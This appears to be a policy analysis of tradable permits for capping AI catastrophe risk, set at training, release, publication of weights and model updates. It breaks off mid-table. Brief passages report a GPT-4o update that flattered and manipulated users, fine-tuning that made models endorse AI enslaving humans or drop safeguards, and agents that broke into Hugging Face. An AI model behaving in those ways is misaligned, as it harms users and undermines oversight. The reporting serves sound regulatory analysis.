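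He answers that bank regulators already manage similar problems when they require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans. The comparison is apt, but large banks may calculate many of the risk weights with their own models, and after the 2008 financial crisis regulators found that different banks gave very different weights to similar assets. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, decided that banks could not use their own models to lower their risk-weighted total below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. An AI regulator would probably want a similar minimum for the multiplier, which would limit how much a developer could save through safeguards.

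### Selling training slots or permits to build chips

A comment under *Secondary Risk Markets* raises and criticizes a cruder idea, which is to auction, say, three training slots a year. The regulator would not have to estimate risk, and everyone could see whether the limit had held. But a more profitable project could outbid a much safer one. Suppose one company expects to make $900 million from a model with an 80 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, and another expects to make $600 million from a model with a 10 in a million chance. The first company would win an auction for the last slot. If each company instead had to buy a $5 million permit for every one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the first would pay $400 million and keep $500 million, while the second would pay $50 million and keep $550 million.

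Slots also don't limit model size. With only three a year, each winner would have good reason to train the largest model it could and derive many smaller ones from it.

The same commenter considers a second design, in which a company must buy "yes" votes from at least 6 of 11 voters before it trains. That would favor projects that look safer, but the money would not go to the people who had judged the risk best. The commenter prefers ordinary liability and insurance, where people bet on questions that will soon have answers.

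Larsen and colleagues propose charging even earlier, before anyone builds the chips. Their scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, recommends how governments should slow the race to build AI far more capable than people. Countries would cap their production of computing hardware and robots, auction permits to build them, and let companies trade the permits. The permits would hold economic growth to one doubling a year, and the proceeds would fund a dividend for citizens, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo.

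*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* notes that selling permits before construction makes the charge harder to evade than a tax on finished machines. But a chip permit tracks risk even less closely than a training permit, because the chip's owner pays the same whether it trains a dangerous model or answers homework questions. This matters less for Larsen and colleagues' main aim, which is to control how fast AI develops.

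Their enforcement plan, described in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, would also be useful for a charge on training. Chip factories, large buyers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections. Data centers that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their runs, and would have to be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed. The post compares this to the rules for makers and sellers of addictive medicines. The comparison is a fair reply to Christoph's worry about surveillance, because the inspections fall on companies with expensive, specialized chips and leave ordinary computer owners alone. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centers that governments could require companies to declare.

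### Reasons to charge at training

A charge on training falls on few companies and few events. Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that regulators could concentrate on the world's 5 to 10 biggest companies. Large runs are also hard to hide. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 chips. Belfield describes how auditors could look for secret runs by sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that the chip is busy with unreported work.

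Payment before training also gives the government early notice. Belfield imagines companies first notifying the government of planned runs, then submitting risk assessments, and eventually needing approval, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. He acknowledges that regulating a model's abilities directly would be better. But governments often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained it, and by then a thief might already have the weights. If developers had to buy a permit as well as give notice, they would have to decide whether a run was worth its estimated risk before spending anything on it.

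A training charge also covers models that the developer never releases, which a charge on release would miss. If the developer unexpectedly publishes a model's weights, or loses them to a thief and then goes bankrupt, it has already paid for that risk, as long as the assessors allowed for those possibilities.

Researchers object that capping training would hold back science. Bornstein and Bedi left training out of their scheme partly for this reason and thought such a cap too harsh. A moving threshold addresses much of this concern, because most academic and small-company runs use far less than a tenth of the largest run's computing power.

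### How a developer could owe too few permits

Splitting a run works best when each piece continues training the same model. Five separate models trained with 10^25 operations each are usually weaker than one trained with 5 × 10^25, so a developer that split a run that way would lose most of the capability it wanted. But if the threshold were 10^25, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, save it, and let a partner company continue from the saved copy with another 9 × 10^24. Neither run would count, although the final model took 1.8 × 10^25. A regulator would see a cluster of runs just below the threshold, and models that score better than expected for their reported computing power.

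Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. They would normally leave out the cost of models that a developer downloads for free, but suggest that regulators might count any that the same developer published within, say, the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and leave its cost out of the total. The Commission's guidelines also address this by treating everything a developer does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model.

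Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* proposes a stricter count, the "compute causal graph", which includes every computation whose result could have changed the model's output. This would catch a split run however many companies took part. It would also require a small company that adapted a free model to surrender permits for computing power that somebody else had used, and perhaps already covered with permits. Casper and colleagues keep their exemption partly because tracing the history of open models is often impractical.

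Distillation raises the same question of what to count. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, leaving out the cost of training R1, the stronger model that V3 learned from. Casper and colleagues would count the stronger model as part of the project. But if a developer distills ten small models from one large one, counting the large one every time charges for the same computing power ten times, while counting it only once means the small ones add no charge. The assessors would do better to estimate how much risk each small model adds.

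A developer can also distill a competitor's model by paying for its answers, without knowing how much computing power was used to train it. Casper and colleagues would therefore set a separate threshold for spending, which the developer's invoices show even when nobody can count the operations. A small model that nearly matches a large one on tests of dangerous abilities would suggest unreported distillation.

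Developers can also make a model more capable after they have surrendered the permits. The Transformer article explains that the growth of pre-training slowed partly because researchers found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. The draft rule would still count more post-training if the developer had planned it, but not better tools or more computing power used for each answer. If these raised a model's risk from 70 in a million to 110, 40 permits' worth of risk would fall outside the cap. A regulator could detect the increase by repeating the original tests on the current model, but would need a separate charge on updates to collect payment for it.

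Assessors still have to estimate the risk of a model that doesn't exist yet. Europe already accepts forecasts for a narrower purpose. A developer arguing that its model is less capable than its computing power suggests can submit predicted test scores, based on how earlier models improved with size. The developer carries the burden of proof, which would be sensible for permits too, since developers will want the forecast to be low.

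Forecast errors do less damage when they are independent. Suppose the assessors forecast a risk of 20 in a million for each of 15 runs, and the true figure for each is equally likely to be 10 or 30. The total will average 300 and usually fall between about 260 and 340, because the errors partly cancel. But if the assessors base every forecast on the same misleading trend, the errors don't cancel. If each model is twice as dangerous as forecast, the total is 600, which exceeds a cap of 500 even though every developer complied.

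Tests on the finished models could reveal part of this mistake. The regulator could then demand more permits, but the companies would already have the models, and thieves could already be trying to steal them.

### A safeguard that saves no permits

The main flaw in charging permits for training runs is that the market gives developers no reason to add safeguards after training, even if every forecast is right. Suppose a developer surrenders 70 permits before training, at $1 million each, and then finds a $20 million safeguard that would cut the model's risk from 70 in a million to 10. Installing the safeguard would not recover any permits, so the developer would be $20 million worse off. If the regulator charged permits for use instead, the safeguard would save 60 permits, or $60 million, and leave the developer $40 million better off.

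The cap still holds under the training charge, because the developer has covered the full 70. But the charge wastes money, because cutting the same amount of risk elsewhere costs about $60 million at the market price, and this developer could have done it for $20 million. In Mansur's model, a charge on fuel causes the same waste. The developer might still install the safeguard to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits, but the permits would not be the reason.

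Christoph's multiplier solves much of this problem, provided the developer plans the safeguard before the run. A run might require 70 permits at a multiplier of 1. If evaluators believed the safeguard would remove six-sevenths of the risk and cut the multiplier to match, the developer would owe 10 permits. Evaluators might be more cautious and cut it by less, or a rule like the Basel floor might limit how far they could cut it.

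| Charge | Cost without the safeguard | Cost with the safeguard, including $20 million to install it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, no multiplier | $70 million | $90 million |
| Before training, multiplier falls to 0.8 | $70 million | $76 million |
| Before training, multiplier falls to 0.5 | $70 million | $55 million |
| Before training, multiplier falls to 1/7 | $70 million | $30 million |
| For use | $70 million | $30 million |

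The safeguard saves the developer money only if it brings the multiplier below 50/70, or about 0.71. If the multiplier cannot go below 0.8, the developer would not install the safeguard, even though it removes most of the danger for less than a third of what the permits cost.

Timing also limits the multiplier, because evaluators can examine only the developer's plans and its record with earlier models before the run. A safeguard invented six months after the run cannot reduce that run's bill unless the regulator gives refunds, though it might improve the developer's record and lower the multiplier on its next model. If the multiplier fell from 1 to 0.6 on a similar run, the developer would save 28 permits, worth $28 million. That would justify the $20 million only if the developer expects to train another large model and expects permits to stay expensive. At $600,000 a permit, the saving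 would be $16.8 million.

The multiplier also gives the developer credit for a safeguard that it may later have a reason to switch off. Suppose the safeguard costs $5 million to build and $15 million to run over the model's life. The developer builds it, earns the low multiplier and surrenders 10 permits. Once the model is in use, the developer can save the $15 million by switching the safeguard off. The risk then returns to 70 in a million, but the developer has surrendered only 10 permits. Christoph's audits would therefore have to check that safeguards stayed on as well as count computing power. The regulator could also demand the other 60 permits before the developer switched the safeguard off, but then it would be charging for how the developer uses the model.

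## Charging permits for internal use and public release

A charge on deployment falls due when staff or customers start using the model. By then assessors can test the finished model and see which safeguards are running, so they no longer have to guess what a training run will produce. The regulator can charge permits once, at release, for all the risk it expects over the model's life in public use, or charge them again for every period in which the developer uses the model or offers it to others.

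### One payment or a payment every quarter

Under a periodic rule, the developer would forecast before each quarter how much its staff and customers would use the model, and for what. Assessors would turn the forecast into an estimate of risk, and the developer would surrender that many permits before the quarter began. If use was on track to exceed the forecast, the developer would have to surrender more permits before continuing. If use fell short, the regulator would count the surplus permits towards the next quarter.

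Suppose a public service carries a risk of three in a million a month, and its developer expects to run it for two years. The developer hands over 72 permits before release under a one-time rule, or nine a quarter under a periodic rule. If a better model replaces the service's model after nine months, the total risk is 27 in a million. If customers stay with it for four years, the total is 144 in a million. The developer hands over the right number of permits in both cases under the periodic rule, but still hands over 72 under the one-time rule.

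The periodic rule also bases each quarter's bill on the safeguards in use, so a developer needs fewer permits if it adds a safeguard late and more if it switches one off. Under the one-time rule, as under a charge on training, a safeguard saves permits only if the developer has it ready before paying, and switching it off later requires no extra permits.

Periodic charging works worse than the one-time rule when permits run short. If demand for AI outgrows the forecasts and the year's permits run out by October, the regulator has to let services close while people depend on them, or issue more permits. Most governments would probably issue more, and the cap would fail. Under the one-time rule, a shortage only delays new models. The regulator could reduce the problem by selling permits for future quarters in advance, so that a developer could buy a year's supply before signing up customers.

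### What counts as release

With a single payment, a lot of money depends on the date of release, so the regulator needs a precise definition of release. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition excludes access given mainly for help developing or evaluating the model. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has almost the same definition.

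A developer that gives 50 outside experts two weeks to look for flaws has not deployed its model, because the main purpose is testing. A "preview" for 50,000 customers is harder to classify, because the developer learns from their bug reports and could argue that it is also mainly a test. A regulator can avoid this argument by charging for both in proportion to the number of people and the length of their access, and charging less when safeguards are stronger. A small trial would then cost little, and a preview open to half the developer's customers would cost about half as much as a full launch over the same period with the same safeguards.

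Paid and free services both need permits, since the danger doesn't depend on the price. A service on a partner's cloud needs them too, but the developer may not see what the partner's customers ask for, and the partner may monitor them less well. Suppose a year of the developer's own service requires 40 permits, with monitors that miss 1% of attempts at misuse. If a tenth of the customers move to a partner whose monitors miss 3%, those customers need 12 permits instead of 4, and the total rises to 48.

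Publishing a model's weights makes the model available to everyone. The July text lists this among the changes that call for a new risk assessment, so a developer that already sells access to a model would face a second event when it published the weights.

The bill also allows for secret customers by letting a developer delay publishing its report on a model when security requires confidentiality, as long as the developer sends the report to the Commerce Department. A permit market could likewise charge permits for such deployments but keep the number private. However, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so a market built on that definition would leave the government's own use of AI outside the cap.

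### Which events the law already recognizes

Some of these events already trigger legal duties for developers. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which became law on 29 September 2025, requires developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, to publish a report on the model before or at deployment. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. All three laws concern safety plans, transparency and incident reports, and none makes developers pay for the risk they create.

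*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's law. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and the state checks their claims. The law is meant partly to gather evidence for later policy, and a permit market would need such evidence before it opened. Europe's second carbon market made fuel suppliers report their emissions for years before they had to pay. But companies send California their internal-use summaries in confidence, and the summaries cover whatever assessments the companies made. To use the summaries to charge for permits, a state would have to require a probability of catastrophe from each company and specify how to calculate it.

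None of the three major frontier AI bills in Congress is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. However, different events would trigger the main duties in each bill.

The MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to his news release on Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. A permit charge at release would fit easily into a system of release approvals,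 because the developer could surrender its permits on the day of approval.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to a charge that covers internal use. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. Rep. Don Beyer, one of its three sponsors, said they were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

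The July version of the FRONTIER Act followed California in requiring a public report at deployment and a summary of internal risk every three months. It would also have made the largest developers hire a licensed independent organization to assess them, including their internal use, and to report at least every six months. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, called it "a visibility bill at heart". Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised it, and Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

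OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets similar checkpoints for the company's own models, requiring a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A regulator could make permits due at both reviews, and assessors could start from the safety case for each. But the company writes the safety cases, and it would have more reason to be optimistic in them if each extra one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe cost it money.

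A market that used these laws' definition of catastrophe would need far more permits. The July text covers any incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The expert survey that put most AI risks at 10% or more used a threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the smaller kind of event is 100 times as likely, a model that requires 40 permits under the survey's definition would require 4,000 under the bill's.

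### A cap on the computing power that serves users

Bornstein and Bedi have worked out the mathematics of a permit charge on use. They would cap the power a company may use each year on computation for its consumers. They exempt training partly to protect research, and they start with use because it brings in most of the revenue and accounts for an outsized share of AI's emissions. They estimate that OpenAI needs around 10^27 operations a year to answer 2.5 billion prompts a day, close to what it takes to train a leading model.

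In the version of the paper from January 2026, which they revised in May, companies above a certain size get their permits free, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that companies would otherwise move abroad. Each company receives

A = O × B × C

where O is the number of operations it performs, B is a benchmark for the power an operation should take, and C is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the regulator can lower for companies that broke the rules the year before. If the company's machines need power E for each operation, its permits cover

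F = A ÷ E

operations. Suppose a company performs 100 units of computation and the benchmark allows 10 units of power for each. The company receives 1,000 permits. If its machines need only 8 units of power, the permits cover 125 units of computation, and it can sell the surplus. If they need 12.5, the permits cover 80, so it has to buy more, cut back or improve its machines.

Bornstein and Bedi then ask how much computation a company would choose. They assume that more computation gives better answers, with diminishing returns. The shortfall in quality after x units of computation is x^(−k), where k is a positive number that controls how fast the shortfall shrinks. Each unit costs a. Without permits, the company chooses x to maximize

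−x^(−k) − ax

One more unit improves quality by kx^(−k−1) and costs a. The company stops when the two are equal, which gives

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

If permits trade at a price b per unit of computation, a company that uses a permit gives up the b it could have earned by selling it. Each unit then really costs a + b, and the company's choice falls to

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the company uses 10 units without permits. If a permit also costs 0.01, it uses about 7.1. Its use would halve if a permit cost three times as much as the computation itself. The number of free permits, F, doesn't affect use, because using a permit costs the same whether the company bought it or received it free. Free permits do change its profit. A company that received enough for 10 units would sell permits for 2.9 units and end up better off than with no scheme.

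They treat the price and the number of free permits as given, but both would change in a real market. If every company received permits for its existing use, all would want to sell and none to buy, and the price would fall to zero, as the carbon price did in Europe in 2007. For permits to have a price, the regulator has to issue fewer than companies would otherwise use, and then the average company loses money.

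Their way of sharing out permits also weakens the incentive to use less computation. O counts the company's own operations, so a company that uses more computation this year receives more free permits later. If its machines match the benchmark, the company eventually gets back every permit it uses for extra computation. The permit price then discourages extra use only because of the delay, although the company still saves by buying more efficient machines. A market in catastrophe permits should avoid this by auctioning them or fixing each company's share in advance.

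Bornstein and Bedi want to cut emissions, reward efficiency and help academics and smaller companies compete. They did not design the scheme to prevent catastrophes, and it could make one more likely, because it leaves internal use uncapped. In the earlier example, a developer has 300 million hours of public chat, at 0.01 permits' worth of risk per million hours. A permit price that cut chat by 29% would reduce risk by about 0.9 in a million. If the developer gave one million of the freed hours to internal agents that can edit training code, at 2 permits per million hours, those agents would add more than twice as much risk as the price had removed.

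The equation still works if permits measure risk instead of computation. If each unit of use carries r permits' worth of risk, it costs a + br. Suppose a and br are both 0.01, so the company uses 7.1 units. A filter that halves r lowers the cost of a unit to 0.015, and the company raises its use to about 8.2 units. Use rises by 15% and total risk falls by 42%. A charge on computation wouldn't reward the company for adding the filter, since the filter doesn't reduce the number of operations and may add some.

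### Keeping a strong model inside

A rule that charges only for release gives a developer a reason not to release. Suppose a model's internal use carries a risk of 16 in a million a year, and public service would add 40 in a million. The developer expects $350 million in profit from the public service before paying for permits. At $1 million a permit, the developer pays $40 million and releases the model. At $10 million a permit, release would cost $400 million, so the developer keeps the model for its own staff and pays nothing for the risk of internal use.

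Total risk falls from 56 in a million to 16 in a million, but the remaining risk comes from internal use, which the cap doesn't cover, so the developer pays nothing to expand it. The developer could use the computing power it had set aside for customers for its own research instead. If internal risk then grew three and a half times, total risk would return to 56 in a million, and the developer would hold no permits for it. The incentive to expand internal use is strongest when permits are expensive, which is when the regulator has set the tightest cap.

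If the regulator charged for internal use too, the developer would owe $160 million a year for the 16 and would keep using the model at that level only if the work was worth more. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". ARI's blueprint also defines deployment to include internal use, on the grounds that a model can reach dangerous capability thresholds inside a company before the public has access to it.

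The blueprint also has a reporting schedule that a periodic charge could use. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own AI research, and would report material changes within four business days. The quarterly schedule suits a permit charge, but developers would have to surrender any additional permits before making a material change, because by the time they reported it they would already have created the new risk.

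Even a charge that covers internal use begins only after training and testing, the stage during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It also leaves the regulator in a weaker position than a charge before training would, because a developer that has already spent $2 billion on a model will press hard for a lower estimate or a larger cap.

### Partners and resellers

For most public use, the developer alone can owe the permits for everyone who reaches its model through a service. It knows the model best and can usually cut off a partner's access. The partner would have to share its logs and let assessors test its monitors. The developer could recover the permit cost from the partner by contract, as European shipping companies can from a charterer.

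The alternative is to charge the cloud companies, which are also few and can see how much computing power their customers use. But one cloud company may host models from many developers and know little about how any of them behaves. If the regulator charged both developers and cloud companies, it would collect twice for the same risk.

Thousands of smaller firms may build products on one model, and checking them all would cost more than it saved. If a firm's customers add 0.05 in a million of risk and permits cost $1 million each, the regulator might spend $500,000 a year on monitoring to track $50,000 worth of permits. It could instead assign such firms a cautious default rate, as California does for electricity of unknown origin, and give a lower rate to any firm that shows its safeguards justify one. The developer would pay the default, so it would have a reason to choose careful customers.

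### The charge for publishing weights

Because publishing a model's weights creates a permanent risk, the developer has to surrender permits for the whole future beforehand. Suppose the published model adds a risk of 100 in a million in its first year, and the risk halves every year after that. The developer owes

100 + 50 + 25 + … = 100 ÷ (1 − ½) = 200

permits. At $1 million each, publication costs $200 million. The answer depends heavily on how the risk changes after the first year.

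| What happens after a first year at 100 in a million | Permits owed at publication |
|---|---|
| Falls by three-quarters each year | 133 |
| Halves each year | 200 |
| Rises to 150 in the second year, then halves each year | 400 |
| Falls by a fifth each year | 500 |

The risk could rise at first because people build better tools for a model after they get it. Nobody has good data on how fast the risk changes, so the regulator could require permits for the high end of the assessors' range and return some if the risk proves smaller. Collecting more permits later is much harder, especially from a small company that has already given its model away.

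The regulator must also decide which year's permits the developer should surrender. If the cap is 500 a year and the developer surrenders 200 of this year's permits, other developers have only 300 left, although publication adds only 100 in a million to this year's risk. Next year the regulator would issue another 500 permits, and the published model would add a further 50 in a million that none of them covered. To keep each year's cap accurate, the developer should surrender 100 of this year's permits, 50 of next year's, and so on. The regulator would then have to issue permits years ahead, as the EPA has done in the sulfur dioxide market, where it auctions some allowances that power plants cannot use for another seven years.

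The publisher should owe the permits, since it is the last party that can prevent the risk. People who download the model are too numerous to charge, and most could not pay. A company that later hosts the model controls only its own service. Sites where developers publish models could help enforce the rule by refusing large models without proof that the publisher had surrendered the permits. If a thief publishes the weights, the developer will already have surrendered permits for that risk, provided that its permits for storing the model covered theft.

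Supporters of open models will object that the publisher pays for all the risk while everyone else gets the benefits. Researchers can study a model they have downloaded in ways they cannot study one offered as a service, and small companies can build on it without asking permission. The objection is fair, and at a price of $200 million few developers would publish a model this dangerous. A government that values openness could buy some of the permits itself, which would keep the risk under the cap, whereas an exemption would leave it uncounted.

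It is also unclear how much risk a publisher adds when a similar model is already available. If the regulator charges only for additional risk, the first developer to publish might owe 200 permits and the second almost none, so each has a reason to wait for another to go first. Charging both 200 would remove that reason but count much of the same danger twice. Additional risk is the better basis for a cap on probability, even though it favors latecomers. Under this rule, a foreign developer outside the system could also publish a strong model without holding permits and reduce the number that every domestic company would need to publish a similar one.

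## Charging permits for fine-tunes and other model updates

Developers usually keep changing a model after surrendering permits for it. They train it further, rewrite its instructions, connect it to new tools and adjust its filters, and any of these changes can make the number of permits surrendered too small or too large. A charge on updates corrects the number each time. It is hard to apply because developers make many updates, most of them harmless, and some of the important ones look trivial beforehand.

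### How small changes move the risk

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Before the release, the update had done well in offline tests and small trials with users, but OpenAI gave too little weight to expert testers who sensed that something was off, according to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a post on the forum of the education company DeepLearning.AI. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

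Flattery is not a catastrophe, but assessors in a permit market would have relied on much the same tests and would probably have charged nothing for this update.

Researchers have produced worse results on purpose. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the model supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model a few selected questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were malicious, including some arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no malicious answers. The effect disappeared when the researchers rewrote the examples so that the user wanted flawed code for a computer security class. An assessor who looked only at the skill being taught would have seen no difference between the two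 sets of examples.

Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards with very little training data. In February 2026, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft reported training an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on a single harmful prompt, a request for a fake news story that could cause panic. The model then complied with 93% of harmful requests, up from 13%, and compliance also rose for kinds of harm unrelated to fake news.

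Other updates do not change the model's parameters. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, sorts changes into four layers: the model, the system around it (tools, data sources, instructions), the safeguards, and the people responsible for oversight. Only changes to the first layer involve training. OpenAI's first remedy for the GPT-4o update was a change to the second layer. It edited the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which took hours, and then restored the older version of the model.

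An update can even raise the risk from a system that the developer did not change. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one program to score how risky an operation is, and another that uses this score to raise the alarm if the patient gets worse afterwards. When the first program's maker improves its scoring, the alarm may become less reliable. An AI developer could cause the same problem by upgrading an agent and keeping the old monitor. If the agent would carry a risk of 1,000 in a million a year without a monitor, and the upgrade raises the monitor's miss rate from 1% to 2%, the developer owes 20 permits a year instead of 10.

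Developers update their models often. Willison (2025) notes that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had five major updates between its launch and May 2025, about one every ten weeks. That count leaves out small changes to instructions, filters and tools, many of which developers never announce. A regulator should therefore expect several large updates a year to each leading model and many more small ones.

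### Charging for the difference

The basic rule is that before an update takes effect, the developer surrenders

permits = (new yearly risk − old yearly risk) × share of the year remaining

If the result is negative, the developer gets a credit. Suppose a service carries a risk of 40 in a million a year, and the developer surrendered 40 permits in January. At the end of March, it gives the model new tools that raise the yearly risk to 60, and it surrenders another 20 × ¾ = 15 permits. At the end of September, it installs a filter that lowers the yearly risk to 52, which earns a credit of 8 × ¼ = 2 permits. Its total for the year is 53 permits, which matches the risk from running at 40 for a quarter of the year, 60 for half and 52 for the last quarter.

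Because the charge depends on time and exposure, a cautious launch costs less. Releasing the new tools to all users for two weeks would require about 0.8 permits, while releasing them to a twentieth of users would require about 0.04. If the trial went badly, the developer could withdraw the tools and owe nothing more. This gives developers a reason to look for faults like GPT-4o's in a small group first.

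The credits resemble offsets, but the baseline is less open to abuse because it is the risk estimate for which the developer has already surrendered permits. Developers can still be selective about what they report. Suppose a developer makes four changes to a model, of which two raise its risk by 3 and 2 and two lower it by 2 and 3. The risk ends up where it started, but a developer that reported only the last two changes would claim a credit of 5. The regulator should therefore grant credits only after assessors have tested the current model with every change in place.

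The estimate can also rise when the developer has changed nothing. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which AI developers sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a signatory to revise its risk report if a serious incident or a better testing method undermines it. Suppose outsiders publish a way around a model's filters, and the yearly risk rises from 40 to 55. The developer could not have surrendered the extra permits in advance, because nobody knew of the workaround. But it can still repair the filters, restrict the service or close it, so it should owe the difference from the day it learns of the problem and have a few days to surrender the permits.

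### Where the law draws the line

Charging for every change would require the regulator to assess every change, so it has to define which ones need a permit. Lawmakers in Europe and California have already faced this question, though not to set charges.

The European Commission treats everything the original developer does after the large pre-training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's life. It chose this broad meaning because techniques such as distilling a model or merging two sets of parameters make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. The definition works well for a continuing duty, since the developer has to keep assessing and reducing the risk for as long as the model exists and cannot end that duty by renaming the model. It would work badly as the trigger for a single payment, because a developer that surrendered 70 permits for a "new model"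 could go on improving the product of the same pre-training run for years without owing more.

The Code of Practice fills much of this gap. If a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that materially alters its abilities, tendencies or access, it must finish a full new risk assessment before putting the changed version on the market. Examples include further post-training, additional tools and more computing power for each answer. Signatories must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed. The reassessment rule is the closest thing in force to a trigger for an update charge, but it is weakened because the signatory makes the first judgment about which changes are material.

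The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the "provider" responsible for the result only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the cutoff is instead a third of the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

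For a model trained with 10^26 operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10^25, which the 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would need about 39 days to perform. The fallback threshold is ten times lower, at 3.3 × 10^24, and the same cluster would reach it in under four days. A modifier can face this much stricter limit just because the original developer kept its figures secret.

Harmful fine-tuning needs almost no computing power by comparison. If the 6,000 examples of flawed code averaged 500 tokens each, training a model with 500 billion parameters on them once would take about 9 × 10^18 operations (6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^6)). That is nearly four million times less than a third of 10^26, and the cluster would finish in about a second.

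| Change to a model trained with 10^26 operations | Extra training operations | Over a third? | Likely effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 6,000 examples of flawed code | About 9 × 10^18 | No | Could be large |
| Connecting the model to the internet | None | No | Could be large |
| Switching off a monitor | None | No | Could be large |
| Long further training on text in minor languages | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably small |

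The Commission uses a relative threshold because a larger model takes more operations to learn a given amount of new data, so a fixed number would treat small models too leniently. That is true of ordinary training, but it has little to do with danger. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and calls it mainly forward-looking. In its questions and answers, it presents the high threshold as a benefit, since most people who adapt a model will escape a provider's duties. For those who reach the threshold, the duties would cover only the modification. A permit market could copy this limit by charging modifiers only for the risk they add.

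The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and enforcement has begun. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer explains in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to require a report. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

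Letting developers set their own threshold is reasonable when crossing it only requires a report, which a careful company would probably write anyway. If permits cost $1 million each, a developer would have a strong motive to set a high threshold, and having to explain itself would do little to restrain it. The law's count of computing power is more useful because it adds the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original run. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations therefore becomes a frontier model if its developer later uses another 1.2 × 10^25 to modify it. But, like the European test, the count leaves out new tools and weaker safeguards.

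### Changes to reactors and medical devices

Nuclear regulators have dealt with small changes to dangerous machines for decades. American nuclear plants constantly replace pumps, revise procedures and update software, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not review every change. Its rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets an operator make a change without asking first, unless the change alters the plant's technical specifications or fails any of eight tests. A change fails if, for example, it would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of an accident or malfunction, or if it could create a type of accident that the plant's safety report does not cover. At least every two years, operators must report the changes they made without approval.

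Before the NRC revised the rule in 1999, an operator needed approval for any change that might increase the probability of an accident even slightly. Read literally, that covered almost any change. The NRC added the word "minimal" as a materiality threshold after long experience without one.

A change that fails a test needs approval, and Regulatory Guide 1.174 sets out how much added risk the NRC will normally accept. The guide measures this risk as the yearly chance of core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down. The figures convert easily into one-in-a-million units.

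| Added yearly chance of core damage | In units of one in a million | The NRC's usual response |
|---|---|---|
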